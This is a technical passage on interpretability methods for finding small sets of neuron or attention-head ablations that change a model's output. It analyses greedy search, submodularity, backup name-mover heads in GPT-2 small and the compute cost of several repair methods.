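Dormant backups are a problem for every score calculated on the unedited model. Suppose units $p$, $b$ and $n$ each have an activation of 1, and the output is $\min(p+b,1)$, so $n$ isn't connected to the output. Units $b$ and $n$ have the same activation, the same gradient of zero and the same single-ablation effect of zero, so no ranking based on these numbers can separate them. But after $p$ is ablated, ablating $b$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

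*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves the general result and tests it on the eight known backup heads for GPT-2 small's name movers. The best attribution score computed on the unedited model ranked a backup above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. Ranking heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were ablated raised this to 94.1%.

A search can safely discard a unit with no gain only if that unit would still have no gain when added to a larger set. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, call this condition null monotonicity. It is weaker than diminishing returns when $f$ is monotone, but an OR gate violates it when $f$ measures damage, because ablating either input does no damage until the other is ablated. Zheng and Raskutti consider the condition most plausible for circuits made of separate modules, and warn that redundancy, nonlinear interactions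 and reorganization after ablation can break it.

Attribution patching can also miss a unit that has a large effect on its own. The two causes that Kramár and colleagues identified, saturation and cancellation, are easiest to see with numbers. When one attention score changes and the others stay fixed, the attention weight follows an S-shaped curve:

$$w(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ measures the score's advantage over the others. At $z=6$ the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. Suppose a patch lowers $z$ to 0. The weight falls to 0.5, but multiplying the slope by the change predicts a fall of only 0.015. The gradient therefore misses 97% of the effect.

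Saturation also makes smaller edits interact. If two edits each lower $z$ by 3, starting from 6, either one alone reduces the weight by 0.045, but both together reduce it by 0.498. Measuring each edit separately corrects the gradient's error for that edit but doesn't measure their combined effect.

As an example of cancellation, suppose a unit's direct effect is 2.0 logits and its indirect effect through later layers is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Opposing effects like these arise when a later component consistently counteracts an earlier one.

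Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total effects for the three worst misses that their correction for cancellation fixed. In two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

### When increasing returns make even approximation hard

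Increasing returns can make greedy search arbitrarily bad, even when every edit has a positive effect. Suppose edits a and b each have an effect of 0.01 alone but 1.0 together, and fifty other edits each add 0.02 regardless of which other edits are applied. With $\tau=1.0$, forward selection picks all fifty small edits, although a and b alone are enough. With smaller individual effects and more small edits, the difference between the two set sizes can be made arbitrarily large.

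Guarantees for supermodular functions therefore need a limit on how much gains can grow. Bassan and colleagues use a bound that depends on curvature, which compares an edit's gain when added first with its gain when added last. For a supermodular function, the bound has to get worse as the last gain grows relative to the first, but their printed formula has this ratio upside down. Edit a gains 0.01 when added first and 0.99 when added last, so the correct ratio allows a greedy set about a hundred times the minimum. The printed version gives a factor of roughly 6, up to an unspecified constant, while the actual factor is 25.

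Other methods besides greedy search struggle too. In the clique network described earlier, each edge neuron is an AND gate that takes two vertex neurons as inputs. If the output flips once $m$ edge neurons are active, and only vertex neurons may be clamped, the smallest flip set is the smallest group of vertices with at least $m$ edges among them. Computer scientists call the problem of finding this group Smallest $k$-Edge Subgraph, with $k$ in place of $m$. The number of active edge neurons is supermodular because each new vertex adds as many edges as it has neighbors already in the group.

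*An $n^{0.3+\varepsilon}$-Approximation for Steiner $k$-Forest* (Chlamtáč, 2026) gives the best known approximation factor for $n$ vertices as about $n^{0.17}$. *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (2016) describes a wide belief that every efficient algorithm's factor must grow as some power of $n$, although the known hardness results don't prove it. Because the exponent is small, the factor isn't necessarily large in practice. For 100,000 vertices, $n^{0.17}$ is about 7, ignoring constants and smaller terms. But the algorithm that achieves this factor isn't ordinary forward selection, which has no basis for its first choice in this network.

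The outlook is worse if the factor has to depend on $m$ alone. Any $m$ edges touch at most $2m$ vertices, and $m$ edges can't fit among fewer than $\sqrt{2m}$ vertices. So the endpoints of any $m$ edges form a set at most $\sqrt{2m}$ times the minimum size. For 45 edges, this crude method might use 90 vertices when ten are enough. Chlamtáč shows that an efficient algorithm with a factor of $m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for any small fixed $\varepsilon>0$, would refute a conjecture that dense groups hidden in random graphs are hard to detect. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020) shows that if a related hypothesis about hidden cliques holds, no algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt m$, even if its running time is polynomial only in $n$ and depends on $m$ in any way.

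Gates with three inputs appear to be even harder. *The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* gives an approximation factor of roughly $n^{0.4}$ for the corresponding problem, or about 100 when there are 100,000 vertices.

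## Measured departures from diminishing returns in trained networks

The simplest way to look for interactions in a trained network is to measure each edit in a group separately and then all of them together. If returns diminish, the joint effect can't exceed the sum of the separate effects, so a larger joint effect disproves submodularity.

### Name movers and their backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports this test for GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The edits set the outputs of the three primary name-mover heads and their eight known backups to zero. The effect is how far the logit difference between the two names drops from its starting value of 2.57. Each figure is an average over four samples of prompts.

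| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Sum / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.07 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 1.23 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.52 |

Ablating all eleven heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so the effect function isn't submodular. It isn't supermodular either, because the joint effect within each of the two smaller groups is slightly less than the corresponding sum.

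The excess arises because backups compensate for missing primaries. The researchers also ablated the primaries one after another and measured how much damage a further ablation did at each stage.

| Primaries already ablated | Average effect of ablating one backup | Average effect of ablating one random head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.009 |

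The backups' average more than doubles, which is impossible under diminishing returns. When the researchers instead weakened all three primaries in steps of a quarter, the average rose by about 0.014 at each step. The backups therefore respond gradually, much like the later components that Ahmad and colleagues studied in larger models.

These figures account for the excess of 0.63 logits. With the primaries removed, the eight backups' separate effects sum to about 0.82 instead of 0.37, which contributes 0.45. Their joint effect at that stage is 1.02, so interactions among the backups add another 0.20. The primaries' joint effect is 0.02 less than the sum of their separate effects, which brings the total to 0.63.

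As a control, the researchers ablated random sets of the same size. They describe the effects as "approximately additive" (a ratio of about 1) but give no figures. This makes it unlikely that ablating just any eleven heads would produce such an excess. But the control is weak, because most randomly chosen heads have too little effect for a large interaction to be likely. Eleven influential heads with unrelated functions would be a better comparison.

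### What the table implies for the submodularity ratio

The last column of the first table is one of the fractions whose minimum defines the submodularity ratio $\gamma$. For groups of up to eleven heads,

$$\gamma\;\le\;\frac{0.67}{1.30}\approx 0.52.$$

With this value of $\gamma$ and a budget of eleven edits, the formula from Das and Kempe guarantees that greedy search achieves only 41% of the best effect, compared with 65% under diminishing returns. The true $\gamma$ may be much lower, since GPT-2 small has about nine quadrillion sets of eleven heads, too many to test them all.

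The limit is much weaker for smaller groups. The separate effects of the three primaries and one backup sum to 0.35 on average, and their joint effect averages 0.38. At least one such group of four must have a ratio no higher than the ratio of these averages, so $\gamma\le0.91$ for groups of up to four. If $\gamma$ were exactly 0.91, the guarantee for four edits would be 64%, only slightly below the classical 68%. These measurements alone don't rule out a good guarantee for very small flip sets.

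The ratio also depends on the choice of units. If one edit ablates all the primaries and another ablates all the backups, their separate effects are 0.28 and 0.30, and the ratio falls to 0.45.

The excess also invalidates the certificates described earlier. A certificate based on the heads' separate effects would wrongly rule out lowering the margin by 1.0 with these eleven heads.

The greedy guarantee also requires monotonicity, which fails across the whole model. Ablating three random heads raised the margin by 0.15 on average, so some ablations strengthen the original answer. The guarantee might still hold if the search considered only the eleven name movers and backups, but the published averages don't show whether every further ablation within that group lowers the margin.

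A low ratio for one group also doesn't mean greedy search will perform badly. In the same circuit, ablating the S-inhibition heads, which help the name movers ignore the repeated name, lowered the margin by 1.31. A search over all heads could therefore do as much damage without finding the synergy between primaries and backups.

### Sycophancy heads

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied attention heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it social situations and told it to play someone who values harmony and avoids conflict. They set heads to zero, singly and in pairs, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the table, L22H9 means head 9 in layer 22, and the last column uses the published ratios, which the researchers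 calculated from unrounded values.

| Heads | Sum of separate KL | Joint KL | Sum / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.57 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.66 |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 3.6 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 4.3 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 6.2 |

Jain and colleagues call the first three pairs synergistic and the last three redundant. The same head can appear in both kinds of pair. L22H9, for example, is synergistic with L22H3 but redundant with L18H5. Ablating the six highest-priority heads together had only 18% of the sum of their individual effects, while ablating the top ten together had 96%.

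However, the KL divergence can make additive effects look synergistic or redundant. An ablation shifts the logits by some vector $v$. For small shifts, the divergence is approximately $\frac12\lVert v\rVert^2$, where the length gives more weight to likely tokens. If a second ablation adds a shift $w$, the joint divergence is

$$\tfrac12\lVert v+w\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+v\cdot w.$$

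The last term appears even though the shifts add exactly. Suppose two answers are equally likely and each ablation moves their logit difference by 0.1.

| Shifts in the logit difference | Sum of separate KL | Joint KL | Sum / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.0025 | 0 | no limit |

If logit shifts are additive, the ratio for a pair can be any value from 0.5 upward. All six measured pairs fall in that range, and their divergences are small enough for the approximation to be reasonable. The results are therefore compatible with heads whose effects on the logits don't interact. The name-mover result doesn't have this problem, because its score is a logit difference, for which additive shifts give a ratio of exactly 1.

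In all three redundant pairs, the joint effect is less than half the sum of the separate effects, so it is smaller than the larger of the two. Once the head with the larger effect is ablated, ablating the other partly reverses the change, so the KL score isn't monotone either. Jain and colleagues also interpret these pairs as backups that can substitute for each other, but backups should produce the opposite pattern, with little damage from either ablation alone and more from both.

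None of these pairs is close to being a flip set. Even the top ten heads together had only 4.4% of the effect of setting a whole layer's output to zero.

### Top-ranked neurons that lower the target logit

Ernst and colleagues found failures of monotonicity among the edits that a search would try first. They had Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French without worked examples in the prompt. They used a modified gradient to estimate the effect of adding an offset to each neuron in the attention heads, and picked the 16 neurons with the highest estimates. They then edited a random selection of these neurons and measured the logit of the correct French word, averaged over 100 prompts.

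Some of the edits lowered the logit, although all had estimated effects among the highest. One-shot ranking would add such an edit and reduce the set's effect. Forward selection would measure a negative gain for that edit at the first step and skip it. The effects also varied nonlinearly with the size of the offset.

The researchers also varied the offsets of two neurons in different layers at once. They report that the neurons interacted and that the logit was highest when the two offsets had different relative strengths. Unequal strengths alone don't prove an interaction. Suppose the effects are

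$$f(s,t)=(2s-s^2)+(4t-t^2),$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the two strengths. The best strengths are 1 and 2, but the effects add exactly. An interaction exists only if changing one strength alters the gain from the other. That would make the best value of $t$ depend on $s$, for example.

The plots cover one task in one model, so they don't show how common these failures are. The score also matters, because a lower logit for the correct word makes a flip harder only if the logits of competing words fall less. Ernst and colleagues optimize a score that compares the correct word with all the others, because an edit can raise many logits at once.

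### Testing for rising gains

A forward-selection run provides another test at no extra cost. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, point out that, for a monotone submodular score, the gain at each step of an exact greedy search can't exceed the gain at the step before. Let $s_j$ be the edit chosen at step $j$, $S_j$ the set after that step and $d_j$ the gain. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
d_{j+1}&=f(S_j\cup\{s_{j+1}\})-f(S_j)\\
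&\le f(S_{j-1}\cup\{s_{j+1}\})-f(S_{j-1})\\
&\le d_j.
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality follows from diminishing returns. The second holds because $s_{j+1}$ was available at step $j$, when the search chose $s_j$ as the edit with the largest gain. Neither inequality requires monotonicity, so if the gain rises from one greedy step to the next, the objective is not submodular, even if some edits lower it.

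The size of the rise also limits $\gamma$. None of the next $r$ edits could have gained more than $d_j$ if added at step $j$, and together they gained $d_j+\dots+d_{j+r-1}$. Provided this total is positive,

$$\gamma\;\le\;\frac{r\,d_j}{d_j+d_{j+1}+\dots+d_{j+r-1}}.$$

In the earlier example with $\gamma=0.60$, forward selection made gains of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. Applying the formula to the last two steps gives $\gamma\le1.2/1.6=0.75$.

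The search must be exact for any rise in gain between greedy steps to disprove submodularity. A search that ranks edits by attribution may overlook a good edit and choose it later, so the gain can rise even when returns diminish. If each chosen edit has at least $1/\alpha$ of the best available gain, only a rise by more than a factor of $\alpha$ disproves submodularity. Random error in the measured gains can also produce false rises.

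A search's gains may never rise even when returns don't diminish, because the search measures only the sets it visits. In the earlier example with fifty edits worth 0.02 each, forward selection gains 0.02 at every step because it never tries the synergistic pair, whose ratio is 0.02.

Gu and colleagues applied the test to image regions, not activations. They revealed an image one region at a time, in the order greedy search chose, and recorded how strongly the model responded to the target object. They plotted curves for two vision models on the same image. Grounding DINO's curve mostly flattened as regions were added, though the gain sometimes rose from one region to the next. Florence-2's curve became steeper. Greedy search still ordered regions better than the two random-sampling methods tested on both models.

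One image isn't enough to describe either model, and the curves may not satisfy the test's conditions. The search maximized a score that combines the response to the selected regions with the loss of response when those regions are removed. If the curves show only the response to the selected regions, rising gains wouldn't disprove submodularity, because the search was maximizing a different score.

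The combined score has a problem that no measurement is needed to find. Let $V$ be the set of all regions and $G(S)$ the response when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The score is

$$F(S)=G(S)+G(V)-G(V\setminus S).$$

Write $I_F(i,j\mid S)$ and $I_G(i,j\mid S)$ for the conditional interaction between regions $i$ and $j$ under each score. Then

$$I_F(i,j\mid S)=I_G(i,j\mid S)-I_G\bigl(i,j\mid V\setminus(S\cup\{i,j\})\bigr).$$

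Replacing $S$ with all the regions outside $S$ other than $i$ and $j$ swaps the two terms on the right and reverses the interaction's sign. So if no interaction is positive, none can be negative, and $F$ must be additive. Likewise, if a circuit search scores a set of components by the sum of the score it can restore and the damage from ablating it, the search can't have the classical guarantee unless that sum is additive across components.

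### What can distort the measurements

Using a different score can change $\gamma$, even if the same sets flip the answer. Suppose a model considers only two answers, the original leads by 3.0 logits, and two edits each reduce that lead by 1.5. In logits the effects add, so the ratio is 1. In probabilities, the new answer rises from 4.7% to 18.2% with one edit and to 50% with both. The separate gains sum to 27.0 percentage points and the joint gain is 45.3, so the ratio is 0.60. A ratio measured in probabilities is therefore weak evidence about $\gamma$ for the logit difference.

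The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. Jain and colleagues compared setting a head's output to zero with setting it to its average. Zeroing had 6.7 times the effect of averaging for L22H11, but only 1.3 times for L22H9. As a result, L22H11 has a larger effect than L22H9 under zero ablation but a smaller one under mean ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ranking heads by their separate effects placed a backup above another head 60% of the time with zero ablation and 75% with mean ablation. The ratio of 0.52 is for zero ablation and could be quite different for patches from another prompt.

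Averaging over prompts can hide interactions. Suppose two edits are redundant on one prompt, where each alone has an effect of 1.0 and so do both together, and synergistic on another, where neither has any effect alone but both together have an effect of 1.0. On average, each edit has an effect of 0.5 and the pair has an effect of 1.0, so the edits look additive. But averaging can't create a violation of submodularity, because an average of submodular functions is submodular. The excess for the name movers must therefore occur on at least one prompt.

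After the researchers ablated all eleven name movers and backups, the average margin still favored the correct name by about 1.27, but accuracy was only 71%. The smallest flip set for the average margin can therefore be much larger than the smallest flip set for many individual prompts.

Normalization also contributes to the measured interactions. When the researchers held its scaling factors at their values in the intact model, 81% of the growth in the backups' effects on the output distribution remained. Most of the growth therefore doesn't come from rescaling, but measurements that include rescaling slightly overestimate the interactions between heads.

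It is hard to generalize from any of these tables because the examples in them were selected. The name movers and backups were already known to compensate for one another. Jain and colleagues report six of the 4,560 possible pairs among the 96 heads they tested. Such examples show that strong interactions exist, but not how common they are among the edits a search would consider.

Finally, the code has to ablate only the intended head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* overwrites one head's part of the layer's combined vector just before the output projection, the matrix that writes the heads' results into the residual stream. Overwriting the same positions after the projection would alter a mixture of all the heads in the layer. In many recent models, several heads also share keys and values, the vectors that determine where a head attends and what it copies, so editing a shared key or value changes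 every head that uses it.

Errors like these can produce false evidence of diminishing returns. Suppose two heads have additive effects of 0.5 each, but the code ablates both whenever it should ablate one. Both separate measurements give 1.0, and so does the joint one, so the ratio of the summed separate effects to the joint effect is 2 instead of 1. The common check of overwriting a value with itself wouldn't catch this mistake, because the output stays the same even if the code overwrites both heads with their own values. A better check is to zero one head and confirm that the layer's output changes by exactly that head's contribution.

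## Re-scoring after each edit, and other repairs to greedy search

One-shot ranking computes every edit's score on the unedited model, so the scores can't reflect how the chosen edits affect one another. Iterative greedy attribution recomputes the scores after each choice, which takes one more gradient calculation per edit. This fixes some of greedy search's failures, but fixing others requires removing earlier choices or testing edits in groups.

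### What re-scoring adds

Re-scoring helps most clearly with duplicates. *Greedy PIG* (Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues, 2023) studies integrated gradients, which scores input features by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. It proves that if only the largest of several features affects the output, all of those features get the same score. One-shot ranking can therefore fill a set with duplicates, as in the earlier example with a hundred of them. If the search re-scores after choosing one, the others' scores drop to zero.

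In each round, Greedy PIG fixes the features chosen so far at their real values, recomputes the integrated gradients of the rest, and adds those with the highest scores. Axiotis and colleagues tested it on 1,466 photographs. For each one, they recorded the classifier's probability for its original answer as they restored the top-ranked features to a blank image. The area under the resulting curve, which is at most 1, was 0.85 for Greedy PIG and 0.26 for ordinary integrated gradients. Both methods used 2,000 gradient calculations per image. Each feature was either restored or left blank, so tuning feature strengths can't explain the improvement.

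Using a single gradient per round instead of a path takes less computation. To compare the versions, Axiotis and colleagues used each to choose five input columns from advertising data, then trained a new network on those columns alone. The network's loss was 0.483 with one-shot ranking, 0.473 with re-scoring by single gradients, and 0.472 with re-scoring along five-step paths, so almost all of the improvement came from re-scoring. However, these results are for input features. In the photograph test, each round also added about 1,500 features at once, so duplicates could still enter together.

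### Distributed Sparse Interventions

Ernst and colleagues repeatedly score neurons inside language models. Their method, DSI, looks for the $n$ neurons, and a strength for each, that best make a model perform a task without worked examples.

1. DSI averages each neuron's activation over 100 prompts with ten worked examples and over 100 prompts with none. The difference is that neuron's offset at strength 1.
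2. It multiplies each offset by a modified gradient to estimate the offset's effect.
3. It gives the $n$ neurons with the largest estimates a strength of 1 and every other neuron a strength of 0.
4. It adjusts all the strengths by a gradient step that makes the correct answers more likely, keeps the $n$ strengths that are largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. It repeats this step up to 50 times.
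5. It repeats the refinement from nine random starting points, for ten runs in total.

The modified gradient is meant to be less erratic than the ordinary one. At an activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. For example, the SiLU function has zero slope at an input of about −1.28, but its output there is 0.22 times its input. The modified gradient also treats normalization factors as constants and halves the gradient through products. For an output of $x\cdot x$, the ordinary gradient times $x$ is $2x^2$, which is twice the output, so halving it gives the correct value.

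Step 4 can drop earlier choices, so DSI isn't purely greedy. Suppose $n=2$ and the strengths are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If a gradient step changes them to 1.1, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1, DSI keeps the first and third neurons and drops the second. Each new gradient also reflects the current edits, including interactions such as the $\delta_1\delta_2$ term in the earlier product example.

Ernst and colleagues tested DSI with 64 neurons on six tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. The table gives average accuracy.

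| Method | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| One-shot ranking, ordinary gradient | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| One-shot ranking, modified gradient | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| DSI | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Iteration raised accuracy by 14 to 34 percentage points with 64 neurons but by only 1 to 9 points with several thousand, so choosing neurons and strengths well matters most when the set is small. The modified gradient made little difference to one-shot ranking on these tasks and lowered accuracy slightly in two of the three models. It helped Llama and Qwen on six other tasks, whose answers appear in the prompt.

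The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of re-scoring, because DSI tunes a separate strength for each neuron, while each one-shot set uses one strength for all its neurons. Separate tuning can help even when edits don't interact and the set stays the same. In the earlier example with effects $2s-s^2$ and $4t-t^2$, the best shared strength, 1.5, gives a total of 4.5, while separate strengths of 1 and 2 give 5. Ernst and colleagues found that DSI's sets differed substantially from the one-shot sets and that neither method consistently used stronger edits overall, but we can't tell from this how much of the gain came from choosing different neurons. A better control would keep the one-shot neurons and tune their strengths separately.

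None of these results shows that a set is the smallest possible. The researcher chooses $n$, and DSI looks for a good set of that size. Ernst and colleagues report that 4 to 32 neurons were enough across a range of tasks, which puts an upper limit on the minimum. If DSI fails with three neurons, a different set of three might still work, because the refinement can stop at a local optimum.

### When no single edit has an effect

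Re-scoring only helps once the search has made a useful first choice. The OR gate described earlier has two working inputs, a and b. If switching the gate off has an effect of 1 and flips the answer, the smallest flip set is {a, b}. But ablating either input alone has no effect, so the initial scores don't distinguish a and b from units with no connection to the output. If the search happened to ablate a, re-scoring would then raise b's gain to 1.

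Suppose a and b are two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and no other head has any effect. If forward selection breaks ties at random, it takes about 48 choices on average to reach a or b and one more to add the other, so it finds a flip set of about 49 heads. A deletion pass would remove all the irrelevant heads. In a real model, though, many other heads have small effects, and the search would choose those first.

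Searching pairs solves the problem. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and {a, b} is the only one with an effect of 1. In a longer search, pair look-ahead compares the gain from the best single edit with the gain per edit from the best pair at every step. But if three heads back one another up, every pair also has zero effect, and the search has to test 487,344 triples.

Integrated gradients can detect the OR gate without testing pairs. Suppose the gate's output is $\min(x,1)$, where $x$ is the sum of its inputs, and we weaken a and b together from full strength to zero. As the sum falls from 2 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each unit scores 0.5. With many candidates, however, the path weakens all of them at once, so the scores depend partly on what happens when most of the network is ablated, which may be irrelevant to a small flip set.

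DSI's random starting points can help in a similar way. If two offsets with strengths $s$ and $t$ have a joint effect of $st$, both gradients are zero when $s=t=0$. At $s=0.3$ and $t=0.2$, the gradients are 0.2 and 0.3, so the refinement can increase both strengths. A random start is not guaranteed to land where the gradient is useful.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids a search over all pairs by having a researcher supply the first part of the set. The method measures every other unit's effect before and after ablating these primary units, then ranks the units by how much their effects grow. For $U$ candidates, it takes $2U+2$ evaluations: one of the intact model, one with the primaries ablated, and two per candidate. With the three name movers in GPT-2 small as primaries, it takes 284 evaluations. Testing each candidate with each primary separately would take 423 joint ablations and would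 still miss interactions among three or more heads.

The results depend heavily on the choice of primaries. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. With those as primaries, the method ranked a known backup above another head only 40% of the time, compared with 94% when the primaries were the actual name movers. In the OR gate, someone would already have to know that a matters, even though its own effect is zero. Trying every unit as the primary would mean searching over all pairs.

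The subtraction in the ranking also helps find backups, which is a different goal from finding the smallest flip set. When heads were ranked without it, only by their effects after the primaries' removal, a backup ranked above another head 76% of the time. This is lower than with the subtraction because heads that were important all along also rank highly, but someone who wants the smallest flip set has no reason to avoid those heads. Both rankings also ignore the direction of the effect, so a flip-set search would have to check whether each ablation moves the score toward the new answer.

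### Pruning and swapping

Pruning removes earlier edits that later ones have made unnecessary, but it can't shrink a set whose members are all necessary. In the earlier example, edits a and b have an effect of 0.01 each alone and 1.0 together, and fifty others add 0.02 each. With $\tau=1.0$, forward selection chooses the fifty small edits, and pruning removes none of them.

Starting from all 52 edits works better. Their total effect is 2.0, and removing a or b lowers it by 0.99, while removing a small edit lowers it by only 0.02. If the search always drops the edit whose removal lowers the effect least, it removes all fifty small edits and ends with {a, b}, after about 1,400 runs. A single pass in a fixed order takes 52 runs, but it ends with the fifty small edits if it tries removing a first. Continuing forward selection past the threshold also helps here, because the next two choices are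 a and b, and the search can then prune the small edits.

Backward search can fail in a large model because applying every candidate edit may damage the model so badly that it produces neither answer, leaving no flip set to prune. If the candidates come from a shortlist, the resulting set is at best minimal within that shortlist.

A swap replaces an edit in the chosen set with one outside it. Swaps are useful when the number of edits is fixed and pruning isn't an option. In the example used to explain the submodularity ratio, edit a has an effect of 0.8 and edits b and c have 0.6 each, but b and c have a combined effect of 2.0. With two edits, forward selection picks a and b and reaches 1.4. Swapping a for c raises this to 2.0. Testing every swap for a set of five heads in GPT-2 small takes 695 runs.

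To shrink a flip set, the search has to replace several edits with fewer, which can also fail. In the earlier example with 62 prompts in two groups, forward selection selects five edits, although p flips one whole group and q the other. Replacing any two of the five with p leaves some prompts in the second group unflipped. The search must replace three edits with p and q together before it can prune the other two. With 144 candidates, there are almost 96,000 ways to replace three of five edits with two new ones.

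### Adding conditions until the answer is secure

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines adding with pruning in a related search for a small set of neurons in Gemma-2-2B that keeps the model's next token the same when the prompt changes slightly. The method fixes each neuron in the set at 6.5 times its largest recorded activation.

WASD first ranks the neurons with Circuit Tracer, a tool that estimates each unit's contribution to an output using a more interpretable approximation of the model. WASD then tries the conditions in that order and keeps one only if it increases the share of altered prompts that produce the original token. When the share reaches 90%, WASD tries removing each condition once. For comparison, Yu and colleagues fixed the top 3, 5 or 10 neurons from Circuit Tracer's ranking, tuning the strength separately for each number. The first test used movie-review sentiment,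 and the second used factual statements.

| Method | Neurons, sentiment | Same token, sentiment | Neurons, facts | Same token, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer, top 3 | 3 | 46% | 3 | 48% |
| Circuit Tracer, top 5 | 5 | 41% | 5 | 49% |
| Circuit Tracer, top 10 | 10 | 31% | 10 | 50% |
| WASD | 1.53 on average | 92% | 2.82 on average | 93% |

WASD never recomputes its ranking, so its advantage comes from measuring each condition's effect and discarding those that don't help. Some advantage is expected, because WASD selects conditions by the same kind of measurement that the table reports. The small sets also depend on very strong edits. Fixing a neuron at an ordinary activation might have much less effect, so the set might have to be larger.

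The method also worked for changing outputs. Yu and colleagues identified neurons on Chinese prompts and held them fixed while the model completed English prompts. The model continued in Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 15% when the neurons came from Circuit Tracer.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss the best solution, but they say it always reaches the required share because the candidates include neurons that represent every input token. But suppose two conditions have no effect separately but secure the answer together. WASD tries each in turn and discards it for lack of improvement, whereas a search that kept both would succeed. Pruning doesn't guarantee even a locally minimal set, because one pass isn't always enough when the test isn't monotone.

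### Removing edits in groups

Deleting edits one at a time is slow when most of them are unnecessary, and it gets stuck when two edits can only be removed together. Delta debugging, which programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program fail, removes groups instead. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers to find a small set of internal units that preserves the prediction when all the others are set to zero.

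The search splits the units into two groups and tries removing each one. If the prediction stays the same, it discards that group and starts again with the remaining units. If neither removal works, it splits the units into more and smaller groups. It stops when no single unit can be removed without changing the prediction. Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight units, of which only units 2 and 4 are necessary.

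| Units left | Removals tested, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | discard 5 to 8 |
| 1 to 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1} | discard 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2, 3}, {4}, {2}, {3} | discard 3 |
| 2, 4 | {2}, {4} | stop |

This takes 11 tests, while one ordinary deletion pass would take eight. Delta debugging needs fewer tests when only a few of many units are necessary. If one of 1,024 units is necessary, it can halve the set each time and finish in about 20 tests instead of 1,024. With $M$ interacting units, the number of tests grows as $M\log M$ in favorable cases and as $M^2$ in the worst case.

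Khadka and colleagues call the result 1-minimal, meaning locally minimal, and note that it need not be the smallest set. Removing groups can still lead to a smaller set than removing single units. In the six-node XOR network, ordinary deletion stops at five nodes. Delta debugging first discards $v_4$, $v_5$ and $v_6$ together, which leaves $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$. The minimum is $\{v_1\}$, but the next split puts $v_1$ and $v_2$ in one group and $v_3$ in the other, so the search never tries removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. A different node order would have led to the minimum.

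For classifiers whose last layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues test each unit once and state that the guarantee still holds. It does hold if no unit counts against the prediction. Otherwise, a single pass can leave an unnecessary unit in the set, as in the earlier example with additive effects of 1, 1 and −1.

### What each repair costs

The table compares the compute needed to choose $k$ edits from $N$ candidates. The last column is for choosing five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Each run is a forward pass on one prompt or batch of prompts, and gradient methods also need backward passes.

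| Method | Failure it addresses | Runs | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ranking | – | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 and 1 |
| Re-scoring by gradient | duplicates, changed effects | k + 1 forward, k backward | 6 and 5 |
| Forward selection | wrong gradient estimates | kN − k(k − 1)/2 | 710 |
| Pruning the result | choices that became unnecessary | k | 5 |
| One deletion pass from all edits | no useful first choice | N | 144 |
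| One-for-one swaps | a poor early choice | k(N − k) per round | 695 |
| Testing all pairs | zero single effects | N(N − 1)/2 | 10,296 |
| Delta debugging | edits that can only go together | order N log N to N² | roughly 1,000 to 20,000 |
| Conditional co-ablation | backups of known units | 2U + 2 | 284 with three primaries |

DSI takes up to 500 refinement steps, each with at least one forward and one backward pass over 100 prompts. That is a lot of computation for one set, but measured forward selection would take 5.5 million evaluations to choose 64 neurons from the 86,016 candidates in Llama 3.2 3B. WASD evaluates every condition it tries on many altered prompts, which took 44 seconds on average with eight GPUs, on top of 38 seconds for Circuit Tracer. Conditional co-ablation took six minutes on one GPU for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

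Some changes to greedy search are meant mainly to save time. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, rank image regions from both ends, choosing the most and the least important region in each round. They report that this is 1.6 times as fast as ordinary greedy search.

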